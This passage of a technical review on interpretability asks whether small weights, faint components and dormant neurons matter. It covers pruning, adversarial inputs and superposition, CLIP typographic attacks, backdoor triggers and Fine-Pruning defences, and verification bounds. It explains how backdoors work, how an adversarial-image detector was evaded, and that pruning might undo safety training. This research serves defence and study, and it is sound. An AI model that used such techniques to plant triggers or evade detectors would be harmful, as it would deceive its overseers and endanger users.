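Sharma and colleagues then searched GPT-J's training text for passages that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. The biggest improvements were on facts that appeared in the fewest passages. We would expect the reverse if the small components stored rare facts. The model apparently stored these facts in its larger components, and the smaller ones interfered with them.

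When the researchers kept only the small components, the model tended to answer with common words such as "the", or to give a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language when asked for someone's native language. But removing those components raised the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0 on its training text. A component that helps slightly with ordinary text can evidently interfere with the answer to an unusual question.

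The gains also depended on choosing the right matrix. Sharma and colleagues searched for the best setting for each task on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest, so the improvements aren't just overfitting. But most of the gains came from neurons in the later layers, and removing components from early layers usually did harm. When Yin and colleagues removed small components from every layer of Vicuna-7B, its scores fell fairly steadily. The results support removing certain small components for certain tasks, but they don't support treating all small components as noise.

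In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) removed a tenth of the components at a time from Pythia, a small language model. In the matrices that feed signals into and out of neurons, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) also found that keeping the largest components isn't always best. At the strongest compression tested, a method that could keep any components of Llama 2 7B did better on every dataset than one that had to keep the largest.

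Staats and colleagues suggest that small components matter mainly after fine-tuning, which could explain why studies disagree. Removing the smallest components from BERT before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions hardly changed its accuracy, but removing them after fine-tuning caused a sharp drop. A simpler explanation may be that fine-tuning can repair the damage when the components are removed first. Staats and colleagues also warn that pruning a model after safety training could undo that training, though they didn't test this.

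### How far the comparison carries

A small weight can carry a strong signal if its input is large. In a simple case, a connection's signal is its weight times its input, so a weight of 0.01 with an input of 100 contributes 1, while a weight of 0.5 with an input of 0.1 contributes only 0.05. Many small weights can also add up to a strong activation. For example, 4,000 inputs of 1, each with a weight of 0.01, contribute 40 in total. Removing small weights can therefore destroy the strong activations seen in top-activating examples.

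Weight size alone is a poor measure of a weight's role, even on ordinary text. Magnitude pruning ranks weights by size alone, while a method called Wanda ranks them by their size multiplied by the typical size of their input. When each method removed two of every four weights from Llama 2 70B, the model scored 56.0% on MMLU after Wanda and 50.7% after magnitude pruning. Its perplexity, where lower is better, was 4.97 after Wanda and 6.33 after magnitude pruning.

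Small components differ from small weights too. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1.1\end{pmatrix}$$

has no small weights, but its singular values are about 2.05 and 0.05. Removing the small component changes all four weights slightly, while magnitude pruning would remove a whole weight of 1.

A closer comparison would rank parts of the weights by how much the loss depends on them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, using *curvature*, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. Removing low-curvature components reduced memorisation but also consistently harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts. It spared logical reasoning and questions whose answers were in the prompt. Tasks that activated the removed components more strongly lost more accuracy. Merullo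 and colleagues interpret this as evidence of narrowly used structures. Such structures are more like a circuit connection with a low average effect than small weights are.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found something similar with whole attention heads. Removing heads that seemed redundant on a benchmark made models recite less of their training text, but the models kept much of their ability to predict ordinary text.

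In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three small language models before and after pruning, then counted how many of the original features had a close match afterwards. Rare features survived much better than common ones. In Gemma 3 1B, after pruning removed the smallest 30% of its weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most common fifth.

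The matching of rare features before and after pruning seems to contradict the idea that rare functions depend on small weights, but the way the autoencoders were trained may explain much of this result. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting weights, only 1–4% of their features matched. They used the same random seed for the autoencoders trained before and after pruning, so both started from the same weights. Rare features receive fewer updates during training, so they may match only because they stayed closer to those starting weights. Repeating the comparison with different seeds would test this.

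Networks can also compensate for lost parts, as GPT-2 small did when researchers knocked out its name mover heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured this on the same kind of sentence. The researchers ablated attention heads in Pythia models until the heads' direct contribution to the correct name's lead had fallen by 0.5 logits. The rest of the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the whole loss, but in the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 logits remained lost. Pruning a small model may therefore do no harm because the rest of the network compensates, rather than because the pruned parts were useless, and the same pruning could do more harm in a larger model.

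## Do adversarial inputs and hidden triggers work through weak or dormant parts?

If adversarial inputs, such as photographs with changes too small for a person to notice, worked mainly through parts that explanations leave out, an explanation could describe a network's ordinary behaviour well and still reveal nothing about how an attacker could break it. Researchers have traced several kinds of attack to particular neurons or directions, some of them weak and others among the strongest in the network.

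### Written words in CLIP

CLIP is a vision system that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that many neurons near the end of CLIP's vision network each respond to one subject shown in very different forms. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man, and an image of the word "spider".

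Written words can therefore change how CLIP classifies a photograph. Goh and colleagues added text to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often CLIP's top answer became the category they were aiming for:

| Text added | Category aimed for | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

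The text changed less than 9% of the pixels on average. Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too.

The neurons' response to text seems to be strong. Goh and colleagues describe it that way, and for at least two neurons they studied closely, the highest activations include written country names. A researcher who looked for top-activating examples only among photographs of objects could easily overlook this response, because those photographs might contain few written words. Goh and colleagues also showed the network images of English words and recorded which ones activated each neuron most. They found three of the four attacks in the table, all except "shark", by looking for neurons sensitive to text, so in those cases studying what activates a neuron revealed the weakness. The attacks do use a rare kind of input, an object combined with a label for something else.

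The same study did find a neuron that responds to different things at different strengths, though this finding is unrelated to the typographic attacks. The neuron, which represents East Africa, responds to flags, country names and other national symbols at its highest activations. At medium activations, which are much more common, it seems to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. Goh and colleagues suggest that ethnicity is weak evidence of a region but is visible in every picture of a person, while a flag is strong evidence but rare. A label based on the top examples would miss the response to ethnicity, which matters to anyone checking the model for bias.

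### Faint directions and fragile patterns

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found a more direct link between adversarial images and something faint. They calculated the principal components of sets of ordinary images, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then divided an image's value along each direction by the typical variation there:

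$$w_i = \frac{u_i \cdot x}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

Here $x$ is the image with the average image subtracted, $u_i$ is the direction of component $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along it. Suppose an attack changes an image by 0.1 along each of two directions. If ordinary images typically vary by 10 along the first and 0.01 along the second, the corresponding changes in $w$ are 0.01 and 10.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to detect adversarial images by how widely the $w$ values were spread over the last few components. They measured the detector's AUROC, which here is the chance that it ranks an adversarial image as more suspicious than an ordinary one. The AUROC was 1.00 for attacks that change an image in a single large step. For attacks that use many small steps, it was 1.00 on handwritten digits and about 0.93 on two sets of photographs. When they required the attack to keep the spread normal,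 the attack failed on every digit and on 92% of the photographs in one set.

Later work weakened this result. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), by Carlini and Wagner, traced the effect on digits to the images' blank borders, where pixels are almost always zero and any change looks extreme. The last 74 components, nearly a tenth of the total, contribute less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. Carlini and Wagner also produced adversarial images that left the late components unchanged and escaped the detector. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that an attacker who knows about the detector can get past it.

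An attack that changes the late components doesn't necessarily work through them. Random noise changes an image by about the same amount in every direction, so dividing each change by that component's usual variation would also make the noise look largest in the late components, which normally vary least. The detector shows that an image is unusual in those directions, but it doesn't show whether the network responds to them. Changing the late components also isn't necessary for an attack, since some attacks succeed without doing so.

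*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) describes a more influential theory. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that image classifiers rely heavily on patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary images but stop doing so after a small, deliberate change to the image. They called these patterns *non-robust features*.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, mention a surprising result behind this theory. Ilyas and colleagues altered images to make a network misclassify them, then trained a new network on the altered images with the wrong categories as labels. For example, a picture of a dog might be altered so that the first network answered "cat", and then be labelled "cat". The new network still learned to classify unaltered images correctly. The changes must therefore have contained something that helps to recognise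 cats, even if a person can't see it.

A classifier depends on fragile features for ordinary images, so as a group they are not weak in their average effect. Individually, they may be weak. Elimadi cites later theoretical work in which fragile features have smaller amplitudes than robust features but are more numerous. An explanation that kept only the largest contributions could then omit most of them, even though together they contribute substantially to classifying ordinary images.

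### How small overlaps can add up

Superposition offers an explanation of adversarial inputs. Because features overlap, an attacker may be able to choose many small activations whose side effects all push the model towards the same wrong answer. This explanation doesn't require fragile patterns in the images.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, illustrate this with seven classes in two dimensions. Suppose their seven arrows are evenly spread, about 51 degrees apart. The network adds up the arrows, each multiplied by the evidence for its class, and scores each class by how far the total extends along its arrow. An input with evidence of 1 for class 1 and none for the others gives class 1 the highest score. Now we add evidence of 0.3 for each of classes 3 and 4:

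| Class | Evidence before | Score before | Evidence after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.90 | 0.3 | −0.41 |

The network now outputs class 2, although there is no evidence for class 2 and the evidence for class 1 hasn't changed. Arrows 3 and 4 both point partly away from arrow 1, so they lower the score of class 1. Arrow 3 also points partly along arrow 2, which raises the score of class 2 by more than arrow 4 lowers it.

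Stevinson and colleagues derived the most efficient attack on a network of this kind. If $v_i$ is the arrow for class $i$, then to replace the answer $s$ with $t$, the change in the evidence for class $i$ should be proportional to

$$v_i \cdot (v_t - v_s)$$

In the example, this gives about 0.85 for class 3 and 0.68 for class 4, but only 0.38 for class 2 itself. The attack mostly changes evidence for classes other than the old and new answers.

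In a larger network, each overlap can be much smaller. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 others, and an attacker activates each of those by 0.05. Each adds 0.0025 to the feature's reading, so together they add 1. If the effects had random signs, the total would typically be about 0.05. Gorton and Lewis point out that a network can learn thresholds that remove small spurious readings, but only if the total stays small. A threshold of 0.3 would remove a total of 0.05 but not a total of 1.

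This makes it riskier to dismiss such spillover as noise. Stevinson and colleagues note that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces. Ameisen and colleagues thought that strong connections between features never active together on ordinary text probably had no effect, but such a connection could still matter to an attacker if a real prompt can activate both features, which researchers would have to test.

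### Does superposition explain real attacks?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues found in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that their small artificial networks became more vulnerable to adversarial inputs as the networks stored more features per dimension. The researchers suggested that the two were connected, but were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability this explained in practice.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea further with networks that compress 100 known features into 20 dimensions and then try to rebuild them. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. But vulnerability dropped when the networks stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

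Gorton and Lewis also trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, which is called *adversarial training*. This made the networks less vulnerable to attacks and reduced superposition. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the network without adversarial training.

The evidence from real networks is less direct because researchers can't measure or control their superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the image classifier ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders had lower reconstruction error on the more robust versions. Adversarial images also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under a strong multi-step attack, but only to 128 under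 a weaker single-step one.

We would expect extra active features if attacks exploit overlaps. But an unusual image might activate more features for other reasons, and the count doesn't show which features caused the wrong answer. Comparing the attacks with random changes of the same size would help separate these possibilities.

Stevinson and colleagues tested a more specific prediction, a formula for the direction of the attack. In artificial networks, the attacks found by a standard search closely matched the predicted direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When a network had enough dimensions to keep every class separate, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

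They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output, which forces the classes to overlap. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. In classifiers with ten categories, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on classes not involved in the attack was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

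Overlaps between classes explain little about attacks on the ten-dimensional classifier, since a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The two-dimensional classifier was also much less accurate, at 59% compared with 89%. However, in classifiers without a narrow layer, the correlation rose when a common training penalty on large weights made them use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

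Adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training can increase the number of features when a task is easy for the size of the network, and reduce it when the task is hard.

Elimadi asked which features a network loses when superposition does fall. He used the same kind of artificial network, but made 70 of the 100 features faint, with a thirtieth of the amplitude of the other 30. Networks with ordinary training kept all 100 features in the two settings where features were rarest, but adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 faint ones in all four settings.

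This fits the idea that fragile features are faint, but the experiment almost guarantees the result. The attack could change an input by up to 10% of the average input's length. When each feature is active on a tenth of inputs, this limit is roughly 0.9, while a faint feature's activation is about 0.19. The attack could therefore be several times larger than needed to erase or imitate any faint feature, and dropping one barely hurt the network's performance. Elimadi acknowledges that the data only approximate the distinction that Ilyas and colleagues drew. The result shows that a network will drop signals too faint to withstand an attack, but not that the fragile features of real classifiers are faint.

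### What a 2.65% difference can show

Elimadi later tested a language model in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026). He trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and the other with adversarial training, then trained the same kind of sparse autoencoder on each. The autoencoders' average squared error was 1.1601 for the standard model and 1.1293 for the robust one, which is 2.65% lower.

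The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in training the autoencoders. Elimadi trained three for each model, and the worst result for the robust model was better than the best for the standard one. The robust model's error was also lower with a second collection of training text. But the size of the difference depends on how he measured it. When he rescaled every activation to the same length, the error fell by about 12%.

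The robust model's lower error doesn't necessarily mean it has less superposition. Its activations also varied more along a few main directions, which alone could make them easier to reconstruct.

The robust model was much less vulnerable. An attack raised its loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the standard model, a reduction of 78%. If vulnerability were proportional to the amount of activation that an autoencoder fails to rebuild, that error should also have fallen by about 78%, but it fell by only 2.65%. Vulnerability could still come from a small but important part of the error, which an average can't show. Researchers could test this by attacking the model, removing the reconstruction error, and checking whether the attack still works.

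Elimadi's results on circuits are more relevant to what explanations discard. He looked for the connections each model uses in the task with Mary, John and the drink, kept those with the highest estimated effects, and measured how much of the model's performance they reproduced:

| Connections kept, out of 32,491 | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
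| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

In the standard model, the first 1,000 connections reproduce 87% of the performance, but the next 7,000 add only 4 percentage points. The robust model seems to depend less on these weak connections. Elimadi reports that the robust model needs only an eighth as many connections as the standard model to reach 95%, but its score falls back to 92% at 4,000 connections. To stay above 95%, the robust model needs 8,000 connections and the standard model needs 16,000, which is only a twofold difference.

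Both models answered at least 99% of the task's questions correctly, so an accuracy test would hardly have distinguished them. Elimadi measured the circuits on ordinary prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that attacks work through the standard model's many weak connections and that adversarial training removes them. To test this, he would need to attack the model and see whether those connections carry the resulting change.

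### Dormant neurons in networks with backdoors

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a network. The network works normally unless an input contains a particular *trigger*, which makes it give a wrong answer. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) studied three published examples in *Fine-Pruning*, a paper on defences against backdoors. The triggers were sunglasses for a face recogniser, a noise pattern for a speech recogniser and a sticky note for a traffic-sign recogniser.

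Liu and colleagues found neurons in the face and speech recognisers that were dormant on clean inputs but active when the trigger was present. Earlier researchers had found the same in the traffic sign system. Liu and colleagues therefore tried removing dormant neurons. They ran clean data through each network, ranked the neurons in one late layer by average activation, and removed them, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data had fallen by about 4%.

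They also tried fine-tuning the networks on clean data, and a combination of pruning followed by fine-tuning. The table shows how often the trigger still worked:

| Network | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-tuning alone did little to remove the backdoor from the traffic-sign network. Liu and colleagues explain that training changes only the weights of neurons that are active on at least one training input. If clean data never activate the neurons behind the backdoor, fine-tuning on those data does not change them. Combining pruning with fine-tuning worked best and lowered accuracy on clean data by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

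Like the imaginary unit R, these neurons are weak on average but strong on the inputs where they matter. Searching clean data for their top-activating examples would reveal nothing useful, but a single input containing the trigger would activate them strongly. While small weights may support useful abilities on unusual inputs, these neurons support behaviour the defender wants to remove.

A dormant neuron is not necessarily part of a backdoor. Liu and colleagues had to remove between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons before the trigger stopped working reliably, and the first neurons they removed were inactive whether or not the trigger was present. A trigger can also work without dormant neurons, because a network can use the same neurons for its ordinary and hidden behaviour.

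The experiments show that a network can do well on ordinary data while dormant neurons control a serious failure. But they used networks deliberately trained to fail, so they don't measure how often dormant parts with large effects develop in ordinary training. Liu and colleagues also tested only image and speech networks of one general design, and they warn that the defence may not work on others.

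### When the dominant feature causes the failure

Some failures come from the features that an explanation would put first. CLIP has a neuron that responds to piggy banks and other things to do with money, including dollar signs. OpenAI reports that researchers could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron with dollar signs. A list of the neuron's strongest responses would have been enough to predict this mistake, whereas most of the explanation for the request in scrambled spelling was missing from the diagram.

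A few strong neurons can account for much of a classification. Goh and colleagues built a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 categories that used an average of three CLIP neurons per category. Its top five guesses included the right answer 56% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but far above the 0.5% expected from guessing. If so few neurons can support an answer, activating one of them with the wrong kind of input may be enough to change it.

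The researchers also gave CLIP a version of the Stroop test, in which the word "red", for example, might appear in blue letters. People take longer to name the colour when the word conflicts with it. CLIP can't take more time on these images, and it made many mistakes when asked to classify them by colour.

Dominant features can also cause harm without an attacker. One CLIP neuron responds to words such as "terrorism" and "attack", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". OpenAI warns that such associations could affect the system's behaviour in ways that are hard to anticipate. The association is easy to see among the words that activate the neuron, but someone who looked at only a few of them might label the neuron "terrorism" and miss the association.

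## Can an explanation cover the weak parts and stay readable?

The 100 images that most strongly activate a ResNet-50 channel account for only about 1.5% of its effect, by the Top Impact measure. Oikarinen and Weng therefore looked for short descriptions that cover a unit's whole activation range. Their method, Linear Explanations, predicts a unit's activation as a weighted sum of concepts.

### Describing every level of a unit

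The method starts with a table $P$ that has a row for each concept and a column for each image. The entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability that concept $i$ appears in image $j$. Oikarinen and Weng take these probabilities from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image.

They then choose a weight for each concept so that the weighted probabilities match the unit's activations $q$ as closely as possible:

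$$\min_w\; \lVert w^\top P - q\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{1-\eta}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2 + \eta\lVert w\rVert_1\right)$$

With $\eta$ set to 0.99, the penalty falls almost entirely on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to zero. The fit includes weak activations as well as strong ones.

This step alone didn't reliably produce lists short enough to read, so they finish with a greedy search. In each round, they try the ten unused concepts with the highest weights and add the one that improves the prediction most. They stop at ten concepts, or earlier if another would improve the prediction too little. The explanation of neuron 136, which responds to snow and dogs, begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. A smaller weight, such as 0.8 for dogs, would predict a weak activation on a photograph of a dog.

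To see whether a description captures what the network uses, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's activation with the predicted value and measured the change in loss. Writing $L$ for the normal loss on an image, the *ablation score* is

$$1-\frac{\sum |L_{\text{predicted}}-L|}{\sum |L_{\text{average}}-L|}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, while always using the neuron's average activation scores 0. These are the averages for the last block of ResNet-50:

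| Score | Best single-label method | Linear, dataset labels | Linear, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real activations | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Ablation score | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The SigLIP version doubles the correlation and more than triples the ablation score, but still removes only 7% of the disturbance caused by using the average. The correlations may be too high, because a model related to SigLIP judged which images fit the concepts. The method kept its lead with a judge from another model family, but its average correlation was only about 0.2 when human raters later did the judging.

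The method takes only about four seconds per neuron after a half-hour setup. Its main drawback is that readers have to keep up to ten weighted concepts in mind. A weighted sum also can't easily describe a neuron that responds to dogs only when there is snow.

The clustered method of La Rosa and colleagues can describe such combinations because its labels are logical formulas. It also shows directly how the neuron's role changes across activation ranges. But its five labels can contain 15 concepts in total, which Oikarinen and Weng consider hard to understand. They believe their method is about as complete and much simpler, although their scores compare it only with single-label methods. Omitting the lowest range, where most labels were too vague to be useful, would shorten the clustered version.

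A single description based on examples at every activation level would be easier to read than either. For the imaginary unit described earlier, snow appears in all 100 strongly activating photographs but in only 90 of the 900 weakly activating ones. Someone who sees ten of each would typically find snow in 11 of the 20 and realise that "snow" doesn't explain all of the unit's activations. But if the other nine activations are noise, looking for something they share could produce a description that is too broad or wrong. Ameisen and colleagues examined features at many activation levels and still mislabelled some that handle arithmetic.

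### Keeping the error during an intervention

Researchers who change a sparse autoencoder's features can leave the reconstruction error in place. Suppose they change the feature activations from $f_i$ to $f_i'$. They can give the network a new reconstruction, which discards the error, or add only the change to the original activation:

$$x' = x + \sum_i (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

With the second method, the network keeps everything that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared the two while trying to improve CLIP's image classification. They amplified whichever features were active on an image, without using any labels. These are the accuracies for one version of CLIP:

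| Images | Unmodified | Reconstruction only | Amplified, error discarded | Amplified, error kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 61.1% | 58.2% | 62.7% | 64.5% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 51.8% | 48.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6% | 36.3% | 39.5% | 58.1% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, discarding the error lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, far more than amplification raised it. When the error was kept, the same kind of intervention improved accuracy slightly.

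These gains say little about whether the features are good explanations. If every active feature is multiplied by $\gamma$ and the change is scaled by $\lambda$, the formula becomes

$$x' = x + \lambda(\gamma-1)(x-b-e)$$

Here $b$ is close to the average activation. If the autoencoder were perfect, $e$ would be zero and the method would only move each image further from the average, which requires no features.

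Keeping the error also leaves it unexplained. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) object to correcting an explanation separately for each input, because the explanation was meant to reproduce the network's mechanism. Someone who has only the features still can't predict what the network will do on the next prompt.

### Using a large error as a warning

The size of the error can at least show when the features are unreliable. Chatzoudis and colleagues calculated the FVU for each image and left CLIP unmodified on images where the FVU was too high. They trained one autoencoder on images from all three datasets above. They set the threshold at a high percentile of the FVU on training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which again required no labels.

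With the 90th percentile as the threshold, they got these results:

| Images | Unmodified | Always amplify | Amplify only at low FVU | Share amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 64.6% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.8% | 0.1% |
| Food101 | 80.7% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6% | 30.8% | 30.4% | 54% |

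Following the warning prevented nearly all the damage on aircraft and scenes. On food, the warning was a false alarm, and following it lost a small gain. The satellite images are more worrying, because amplifying only the 54% with low error did slightly more harm than amplifying all of them. A higher threshold nearly removed that loss, but the right threshold wouldn't have been obvious without labels.

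A small error can also be in an important direction. Kissane and colleagues' two autoencoders differed only modestly in FVU on chat text, but one captured the refusal direction much better than the other. In a language model with massive activations, FVU could look low on almost everything unless researchers corrected for those activations first. An alarm based on error size would probably have gone off for the malware request in scrambled spelling, but it might miss a small error that changes whether a model refuses.

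### How many inputs does a worst-case test need?

For circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many inputs a researcher must test to put a limit on the circuit's error for most of a task. Suppose we want a number that is at least as large as the true 99th percentile of the divergence between circuit and model. We draw $n$ independent inputs, sort their divergences, and choose one slightly above the sample's own 99th percentile. If $p$ is the percentile as a fraction and $\epsilon$ is the safety margin, we take the value in position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil$, counting from the smallest. It is high enough with probability

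$$\Pr(\text{bound holds}) = F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil-1;\; n,\,p\big)$$

$F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the probability that no more than the stated number of the $n$ inputs fall below the true percentile. The formula gives these sample sizes:

| Percentile | Margin $\epsilon$ | Confidence | Inputs needed | Value to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.01 | 95% | 1,282 | 52nd worst |
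| 99th | 0.005 | 95% | 1,049 | 6th worst |
| 99th | 0.005 | 99% | 1,736 | 9th worst |
| 99.9th | 0.0005 | 99.9% | 31,236 | 16th worst |

The jump in the last row comes partly from the stricter confidence level and smaller margin. If we used the worst value in the sample as the limit instead, 299 inputs would be enough for the 99th percentile at 95% confidence, but the limit would usually be looser.

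These tests are practical to run and add only one number to report beside the average. But no sample can put an upper bound on the divergence across all inputs. A failure that occurs on 1 input in a million has about a 97% chance of being absent from 31,236 inputs, and a larger sample can still miss rarer failures. The divergence on an unseen input can be arbitrarily large, because it grows without limit as the circuit's probability for the model's answer approaches zero. In the example of a component with two jobs, the second job occurs on 1 input in 10,000, so a circuit could omit it completely and still have a perfect score at the 99.9th percentile.

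The inputs also have to be independent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating the million mixed pairs in their main test as only 1,000 samples, because the pairs reuse the same sentences. That gives about 93% confidence in the limit for the 99th percentile. The limit also applies only to the kind of input sampled. For example, they ask what would happen if Mary planned to give someone an atomic bomb, an object that none of their sentences mention.

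### Checking every input in a region

A researcher can put an upper limit on how far a circuit's output differs from the network's by calculating over a whole set of inputs at once instead of sampling from it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* joins the network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then calculates how far the two outputs could differ anywhere in a chosen region of inputs. In the paper's tests on standard image models, circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after even tiny changes to the input.

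*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver on small transformer circuits that can either confirm a short symbolic explanation or return an input where the explanation fails. This counterexample is often more useful than a score because a researcher can use it to find the missing part. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about attention from one input to a limited neighbourhood around it.

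Ladner and Althoff applied verification to sparse autoencoders and transcoders for language models. Their motivation was that harmless-looking changes in wording can change which features are most active. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated features for that meaning of "culture", but a paraphrase activated features for workplace culture. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the 20 strongest features of a GPT-2 autoencoder had an overlap of only 0.27 in the worst layer. (This divides the number of shared features by the number in either list, so it means that about 8 or 9 of the 20 stayed the same.)

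They then formed a continuous region containing all the activations produced by different wordings, and calculated an upper limit on the reconstruction error anywhere inside it. Training the autoencoder to keep this limit low reduced it by about 90% in layer 6 of GPT-2. It also cut the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9, so in this case a smaller worst-case error didn't require a longer explanation.

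The new autoencoder's features were still unstable. Ladner and Althoff could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 under rewording. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word on 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. The method also doesn't yet work on an entire language model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate region at each layer.

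### Proofs that assume the worst about the remainder

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove how accurate a network is over all its possible inputs. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no layers of neurons, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

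The head's mechanism is simple. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, and the head copies the number it attends to most. If the largest number is 53 and the next is 50, the 53 gets about 40 times as much attention. Most of what this description leaves out is small, but a proof has to account for it. Gross and colleagues therefore assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt accuracy most. Ordinary ablation is a much less strict test because it replaces them with typical values.

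A *compact proof* uses an explanation to avoid checking every input. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to verify it:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Separate the network's main paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Same, without tracking shared inputs | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

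Separating the main paths made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter lowered it by another 25 points. The real accuracy stayed the same throughout, so the drops in guaranteed accuracy show how much harm the researchers could no longer rule out.

The last row shows why small unexplained parts are a problem. Suppose one part contributes −5 on some inputs and 5 on others, and a second part always contributes the opposite, so their sum is always zero. Someone who works out the worst case for each part separately has to assume −5 from both, for a total of −10. Gross and colleagues doubled the guarantee by keeping track of inputs that the two parts share, without making the proof noticeably longer.

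This gets worse when several calculations follow one another. If the worst case is 10 times the typical error at each of three steps, it can be 1,000 times the typical error by the end. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, they could no longer guarantee any useful accuracy. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in larger networks.

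Later work extended compact proofs to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains a layer of neurons that earlier studies of modular addition had left unexplained, and backs the explanation with a formal proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses proofs to compare rival explanations of the same network, and its own explanation gives a tighter guarantee with a shorter proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity. They are a good way to score explanations of toy networks, but so far they offer little protection against incomplete explanations of large language models.

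### Estimating the chance of a rare output

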